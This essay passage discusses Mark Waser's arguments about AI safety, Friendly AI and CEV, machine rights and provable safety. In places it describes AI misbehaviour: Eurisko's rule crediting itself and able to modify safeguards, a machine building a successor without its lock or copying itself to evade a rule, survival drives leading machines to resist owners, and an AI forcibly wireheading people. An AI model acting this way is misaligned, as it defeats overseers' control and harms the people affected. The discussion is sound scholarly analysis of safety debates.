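Waser began to put this problem in terms of the machine's self in his 2011 BICA paper on consciousness, self and "free will". For BICA 2012 he took up the AI researcher Alexei Samsonovich's hypothesis that a learning machine whose initial abilities were above a "critical mass" could acquire whatever a typical human learner can. Waser planned to build a self just above that level and let it learn.

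Waser had a philosophical reason for wanting the machine to have a self. A machine in an open world must decide which of countless facts are relevant to what it is doing, which philosophers call the frame problem. It must also decide what to do next, and as David Hume observed, facts alone never settle what it ought to do. Waser thought that solving both problems requires intentionality, by which he meant having purposes and meanings of one's own. Following the philosopher John Haugeland, he described the intentionality of existing computers as borrowed, because their symbols mean only what people say they mean. He expected borrowed purposes to fail as soon as a system left the closed, fully specified worlds its builders had prepared it for.

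Waser's 2013 paper on safe autopoiesis again placed intentionality at the centre, and traced the difficulties of AI to a lack of grounding or boundaries, either physical or "existential". An autopoietic system maintains and rebuilds itself, as a living cell does when it makes its own molecules. Because such a system has to keep itself going, facts about its surroundings can matter to it. It also has a reason to protect itself from people, as Omohundro feared.

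In 2014 Waser recommended making a machine's self fairly human-like, because people know their own region of the space of possible minds better than any other. He was concerned with how many nearby attractors could pull a design off course. He added that the resemblance could mislead designers into overlooking dangers from which humans happen to be protected, partly because they cannot completely rewrite themselves. People are prone to addiction and greed, but he thought they are usually saved by guilt, shame and other emotions that they cannot simply remove.

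His technical evidence comes from Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that invented its own rules of thumb and rated their worth. One new rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat found that whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because Eurisko's rules could modify all of its code, they could also modify any safeguard. Lenat finally put a small part of the program where the rest could not change it. Another machine-made rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. Eurisko happened to delete that rule among the first.

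Waser's remedy is similar to Lenat's. The self would have moral emotions that it could not edit and that could overrule its reasoning. Humans, by contrast, can talk themselves out of a moral feeling, and Waser wanted to prevent a machine from doing the same. He cites research suggesting that much human reasoning serves to win arguments and to deceive oneself. The emotions and a deliberate commitment to Haidt's rule would together hold the machine to good conduct, much as in the AGI-10 design.

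Eurisko supports the case for a lock, but only for a fairly weak program. Its rule cheated by accident, and Lenat only had to put the code out of its reach. A capable machine could use Omohundro's workaround and build a second machine without the lock. Waser's best answer would be that a machine with well-designed guilt wouldn't want to. If so, his design relies on the machine's motives to protect the lock, as Yudkowsky relied on the structure of the machine's goals. A permanent emotion would also preserve any mistake its designers made, so a machine that felt guilty about something harmless could not learn to stop, as people sometimes can.

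One of Waser's proposed emotions is meant to address the central weakness in his case for benevolence, which is that a player might be strong enough to end the game. He argued that individuals of peerless power, efficiency, size and speed cause a community far more trouble than they are worth, so he proposed an unbreakable emotional rule that "no self will want to be without peer". This would help if it worked, because a machine that wants equals has a reason not to outgrow everyone who could restrain it. However, the restraint would come from the designers rather than from the machine's reasoning about its own interests. A machine might also satisfy the rule by copying itself, since the copy would be a peer but might share its plans.

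### What was built

Waser's 2014 paper contains no program or experiment. He suggests a moral utility function but gives no formula for it and calculates no scores. He ends with plans to continue quantifying morality and to try to measure diversity and justice. In 2016, he and David Kelley published a proposal for adding a moral motivational system to the Independent Core Observer Model, Kelley's design for an artificial mind.

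In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Bill Hibbard cited Waser's 2010 and 2011 papers alongside work by Yudkowsky, Omohundro and himself on the ethical design of AI, and described much of this work as "closely reasoned but not mathematical". He classed Waser's 2010 design among proposals to make machines share human values, and saw an obstacle for all of them. People cannot write down their values accurately, so a machine would have to learn them, but a machine powerful enough to do that would be unsafe until it had learned them.

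His way out has two stages. A first agent watches people and reports a statistical model of the world, including each person's values, but takes no other action. A second agent then acts on the model. It gives a possible future *h* the value

*U*(*h*) = (1/*n*) × [*f*(*u*₁(*h*)) + … + *f*(*u*ₙ(*h*))]

where *u*₁(*h*) is the score between 0 and 1 that the model of the first person gives to that future, and so on for all *n* people. The function *f* rises more steeply at low scores, so improving a bad life counts for more than improving a good one by the same amount. (The full version also averages over uncertainty about the world.)

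Two details of this formula deal with loopholes that Waser's third goal leaves open. Hibbard fixes the list of people when the second agent starts work, so the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easier to please. He also scores every future by the values those people had at that time, so the agent gains nothing by changing what they want.

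## What did Waser hold against Friendly AI, and how did its defenders reply?

Waser presented his case against Friendly AI at a workshop that included some of its defenders. AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011) lists *Rational Universal Benevolence* for 4 August, in a workshop on the ethics of advanced AGI, with Omohundro, Shulman and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute on the same programme. In the paper's abstract, printed in the volume edited by Schmidhuber and colleagues, Waser accuses Friendly AI's advocates of staking humanity on a single untested design, letting fear dictate people's lives, dividing the universe into "us vs. them", and rejecting the value of diversity. Elsewhere he added that a Friendly AI would be a slave and that nobody could prove it safe.

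### One untested design

Yudkowsky meant his architecture to recover even from programmers' errors in the super-goal and the philosophy behind it. Waser compared the plan to climbing without a rope. He worried about the early stages, before the machine had worked out what Friendliness is. The further the machine starts from the right answer, the more data and computing power it needs to get there, and early on it will probably be short of both. It might then act on a bad approximation of what people want while already strong enough to impose it.

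Waser described one way Friendly AI could go wrong. The machine notices that evolution gave people a few basic wants, such as feeling safe, feeling good and reproducing, and that their other wants grew out of these. It concludes that the basic wants are the simplest account of human volition. So it forcibly protects people's bodies, constantly stimulates the pleasure centres of their brains, and clones them when their bodies wear out, even if they object.

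A defender of CEV can answer that people who knew more and thought faster would not want this, so a machine that did it would not be following CEV. Waser had complained about this kind of answer on LessWrong. He argued that CEV was described too loosely for anyone to show it was a bad solution, because its supporters could answer any failure by changing their idea of what people would want. The complaint is only partly fair. CEV describes an aim, which can't be false, though Yudkowsky had not written a procedure for reaching it that could be tested. One LessWrong commenter granted that CEV "needs work" and is not technical, but valued its warnings about tempting mistakes. Waser also said he had "radically different ideas" from most people on the site about where CEV would end up. This is decent evidence for his complaint, since people who accepted the same wording expected different machines.

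Others shared his dislike of relying on a single approach. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong post about the Singularity Institute, compares a 10% chance of achieving complete safety with a 40% chance of achieving a safeguard that is only 40% reliable. If a failed plan gives no protection, the ambitious plan leads to safety 10% of the time and the modest one 16%. These invented numbers show why somebody might prefer a worse safeguard that is easier to build, particularly if other groups are going to build AGI anyway. The post recommends working on both. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, went further. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reports that he thought any AGI set to maximise a supposedly Friendly goal would be extraordinarily dangerous, even if its builders believed their argument for its safety was airtight.

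Friendly AI's defenders could reply that they did not choose to stake everything on one attempt. If the first superintelligence can overpower everyone, its builders get only one attempt, whatever design they use. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes "many roads to ruin" and no second chances. Waser's design would also have to work the first time, however well established he thought its basis in game theory and evolutionary ethics was.

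Waser asked whether people need an AI that does what humanity wants, or could survive with one that "merely" plays well with humanity. The second kind has one advantage, because a small error in its rules might leave people free to notice and complain. That advantage disappears if the AI can ignore the complaints.

### Fear

Waser compared Friendly AI researchers to a novice climber who hugs the cliff so tightly that he cannot see where to put his feet. This is a weak argument, because frightened people are sometimes right. He also believed that badly designed machines could be dangerous, so he was objecting to how afraid people were and how they responded.

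Ben Goertzel made a better version of the objection in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "scary idea" is that an advanced AGI built without a provably Friendly architecture will probably improve itself very quickly and do terrible harm. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for this idea, so he constructed one himself. In the comments collected under *SIAI, Yudkowsky, Friendly AI, CEV, and Morality*, Waser asked for a single link to a "well-structured top-down argument". When readers offered him a collection of posts, he replied that he had read nearly all of them and that most people never would. He suggested that the institute recruit an opponent to write a counter-argument alongside its own, and volunteered "a ridiculous amount of time" for the job.

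The request was reasonable. The institute's researchers were by then writing conference papers, including the one by Fox and Shulman that Waser attacked, but a newcomer still had to assemble most of the case from blog posts. Despite their fear, the defenders did not oppose AI as such. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain on their website that humanity should build superintelligence someday, after taking the time to understand it much better.

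### Whose wishes count?

CEV draws on the wishes of humanity, and Waser thought this meant the machine would not be concerned with anyone else. His blog post *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: The Next Generation* illustrates the point with a trolley problem, a puzzle in which someone must choose whom a runaway trolley will kill. In his version, the Friendly AI saves one human and lets five non-humans die. He proposed replacing "humankind" in Yudkowsky's text with "members of the community".

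The example needs more detail before it counts against CEV. Most people would save a human over five ants, and many might hesitate if the five were chimpanzees or machines that could talk and make plans. CEV does not tell the AI to prefer humans, and people who knew more might want it to save the five. But Waser's charge holds to the extent that the non-humans' lives would then depend on human sympathy, with no say of their own.

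He also feared for humans who differ from the majority. Evolution makes creatures diverge to suit different circumstances, so he expected human wishes to diverge too, and thought that forcing them together would not help anyone who disagreed with the result. He quoted Yudkowsky's answer to a question about a world where only 20% of people turn out to be nice. Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility", under CEV as he then understood it, that the other 80% would vote to disenfranchise them. Waser was appalled that anyone was "proclaiming" such a plan as the leading solution to the danger of AI. That is unfair to Yudkowsky, who was admitting a way the plan might fail. CEV also doesn't force wishes to converge, and if they hardly do, the machine should do very little.

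Waser's alternative has two grades of membership. Anything that has goals and can learn to pursue them better deserves moral consideration, partly because it may one day fight back. Anything that also accepts the rules of rational universal benevolence becomes the moral equal of every other member, with the same rights and responsibilities. Each member is the sole judge of its own desires. Others may overrule a member only if it acts selfishly in a way that harms the community, or if it is so immature or irrational that a future rational version of it would certainly agree with them. Waser called the exceptions for immaturity and irrationality the child and insanity clauses.

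Waser did not say who would apply these tests. His example of a disputed rule is gay marriage. He argued that if gay people say they need the right to marry in order to cooperate fully, letting them marry is moral unless the vast majority see a clear and present danger to cooperation. But a frightened majority can see dangers that aren't there, so a minority's rights could still depend on a vote.

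Humans could fail the tests as well. In *Rational Universal Benevolence* Waser wrote that a universally benevolent machine will cooperate with people "if we are UBEs", his abbreviation for universally benevolent entities. UBEs may defend themselves against outsiders and charge them the cost, which he called a "stupidity tax". This still divides the world into us and them, but by conduct instead of species. It is fairer, since anyone willing to cooperate can join, but riskier for humans, whose place under CEV does not depend on how a machine judges their behaviour.

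Waser saw a danger in making "humanity" the protected group, because people might change until they no longer fit the machine's definition of it. He imagined an AI that gives everyone an idle life in a private universe, then becomes more intelligent, decides that humans are essentially social creatures that survive by their own efforts, and concludes that no humans are left to protect. A definition based on having goals would avoid that problem, but the idle people might no longer be cooperating with anyone, so they could lose their full membership of Waser's community too.

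### Is a willing servant a slave?

On 10 June 2010 Waser published a blog post, *A Dangerous "Friend" Indeed*, and announced it on LessWrong. He argued that Friendly AI was slavery, which he defined as "being forced to do something against your best interest". The next year he said that machines with no goals of their own are submitting to people rather than cooperating with them.

LessWrong readers tried to clarify the charge of slavery. One asked whether it would be slavery to create a being identical to a human except that its greatest desire was to serve, and supposed that many people would say yes. Another advised dropping the word "slavery" because it prevented clear thinking, and said that if making such a creature counted as slavery, it was a kind that "seems perfectly fine to me".

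A third reader separated goals from interests. A thermostat has the goal of keeping a certain temperature, but setting its dial doesn't wrong it, because nothing can be good or bad for it. The reader imagined a machine intelligent enough to grow, prepare and brew a perfect cup of tea for anyone who asked, and designed to want this above all else. People tend to feel that such a mind would "chafe" and have better things to do. Another commenter asked where those better things would come from. The machine would do something else if it wanted to, so if it keeps making tea, a human observer has only imagined its boredom.

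This is a good answer to anyone who expects the machine to rebel, but a weaker one to Waser's definition, which concerns the machine's best interest rather than its desires. A person raised from birth to want only servitude might never feel forced, yet most people would think that whoever raised her had seriously wronged her. The tea machine is more like her than like the thermostat if its life can go well or badly for it, and its contentment does not settle whether it can.

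Another defender argued that a Friendly AI would solve the problem itself, because its job is to improve the whole world and it is part of that world. If making it a servant was wrong, it would change its own nature, unless the drawbacks were too great. The defender was assuming that its builders had given it the right values. The correction also depends on what humans want, as does the rescue of the five non-humans. If people on reflection did not care what happened to their machines, a Friendly AI would have no reason to free itself.

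Yudkowsky had another answer to the charge of enslavement. In his 2004 text on CEV, he warned that "Artificial Intelligence" was a misleading name and that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. If the system is a process and not a person, nobody is enslaved. Waser thought the new name disingenuous, a way to calm people's instinctive unease about threatening something that wants to survive. He suggested on LessWrong that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. He was right that a name cannot settle whether the system is a person. Trying to build one that isn't is still a sensible aim, but it is hard to know whether one has succeeded.

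The charge also applies to Waser's own design. In 2011 he called using any being without its informed consent one of the worst things anyone can do. Yet his machine would have moral emotions that it could not edit, installed before it could consent to anything. He could compare this to raising a child, who does not choose her conscience either, but the designers of a Friendly AI could make the same comparison.

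The thread turned into a quarrel. Readers voted Waser's comments down until the site hid them, and he called this "a very effective censoring mechanism" and blamed one user "and his cronies". A reader told him that people were downvoting him for advertising his blog, insulting others and explaining himself unclearly, and suggested reading his comments aloud before posting. The complaint about clarity had some basis, since readers disagreed about what his post meant and one reversed his view of it after rereading. Waser later returned, still convinced that the site held some wrong assumptions that "have become gospel". After another round of downvotes he admitted that he had misunderstood how the community worked and had, "if unintentionally, abused my welcome". But he still argued that newcomers learn by making mistakes and that the site should give them somewhere to make them.

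### Rights as a safety measure

Waser's objection to slavery was practical as well as moral. The title of his 2012 paper on self-improving machines gives safety and morality as reasons to recognise them as moral patients and agents. He had explained the safety reason the year before. Evolution has taught people not to threaten a "cornered beast", and he thought denying a powerful machine any right to survive was just as unwise. He didn't believe that designers could reliably stop a survival drive from emerging, and called the hope that they could "the Jurassic Park Syndrome".

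A Friendly AI might well develop a drive to survive, as Omohundro's argument predicts. But it would want to survive in order to help people, so it would have no reason to defend itself against them when its death would help them more. Waser's warning applies to a machine whose designers tried to make it Friendly and failed. In *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, he called submission to slavery unstable "when you don't have to", and a machine with other goals would no longer have to submit once it grew too powerful for its owners to control.

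The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein developed a similar argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They start from a world in which humans and capable AI systems want different things and the law treats the AIs as property. Each side then has a reason to disable the other first, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to treat the AIs kindly does not help much, because they have little reason to believe it. Salib and Goldstein would instead give them the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Both sides could then trade, and the expected gains from years of trade would make peace worth more than an attack.

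They ask for much less than Waser did. He wanted full moral equality for every machine that accepted his rules, whereas the rights they propose are meant to keep the peace, and their argument works even if the machines feel nothing. They also explain how a right could change a machine's calculations, while Waser mostly relied on the general advantages of cooperation. Like his argument, theirs works only while people have something worth trading for.

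### Can anyone prove an AI safe?

Waser also argued that provable safety is mathematically impossible. He relied on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. Under this theorem, if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property.

The reasoning is short. Suppose somebody had a perfect safety checker, and wanted to know whether some program *P* ever finishes running.

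1. Write a new program *Q* that first runs *P* and then, if *P* finishes, does something unsafe.
2. If *P* runs for ever, *Q* never reaches the unsafe part. So *Q* is unsafe exactly when *P* finishes.
3. Give *Q* to the checker. Its verdict reveals whether *P* finishes.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program. Waser inferred from this that nobody could prove an AI to be Friendly.

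The inference fails because Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must handle every program. Engineers need to prove something about only one program, and they can write it so that the proof is possible. No general method can decide whether any given program finishes, but a program that counts down from ten to zero and then stops clearly does. Yudkowsky gave the example of a computer chip, whose design human engineers and software can prove correct together, though neither could do so alone. He thought an AI might combine the two abilities when it rewrote its own code. It could refuse any change that it could not prove safe. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, though the AI would miss some improvements.

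Yudkowsky wanted proofs because small risks add up. Suppose a machine makes a million changes to itself, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals. The chance that its goals survive all of them is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. Careful testing is unlikely to make the risk from each change small enough, but a proof might.

Löb's theorem causes more trouble for this plan, and Waser would have had a stronger case if he had started with it. The machine's successor is supposed to act only on what it has proved safe. To conclude that the successor's actions will therefore be safe, the machine must trust that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent system of proof that is strong enough for arithmetic cannot establish this about itself in general. Researchers associated with MIRI worked on the problem. A critic objected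 that the machine could choose successors simple enough to check directly, as existing verification software does. One of the researchers replied that the first machine can't check its millionth descendant directly, because far cleverer machines will have designed it, so at some point it has to rely on general trust.

In December 2012 Waser and Yudkowsky argued about provable safety on Facebook. By Waser's account, Yudkowsky complained that Waser was misrepresenting his position, and offered an estimate of the risk in the design itself. Somebody who estimates that risk is not promising a guarantee. The complaint also fits Yudkowsky's earlier call for a mind whose changes to itself would be "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic", which demands proof that the mind would keep its goal, not that the goal was the right one. Waser read him differently, as did Goertzel, who took the institute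 to be demanding a "provably Friendly architecture". But if the proofs cover only the changes, they don't protect against a mistake in the original goal, and the machine would preserve that mistake through every later version.
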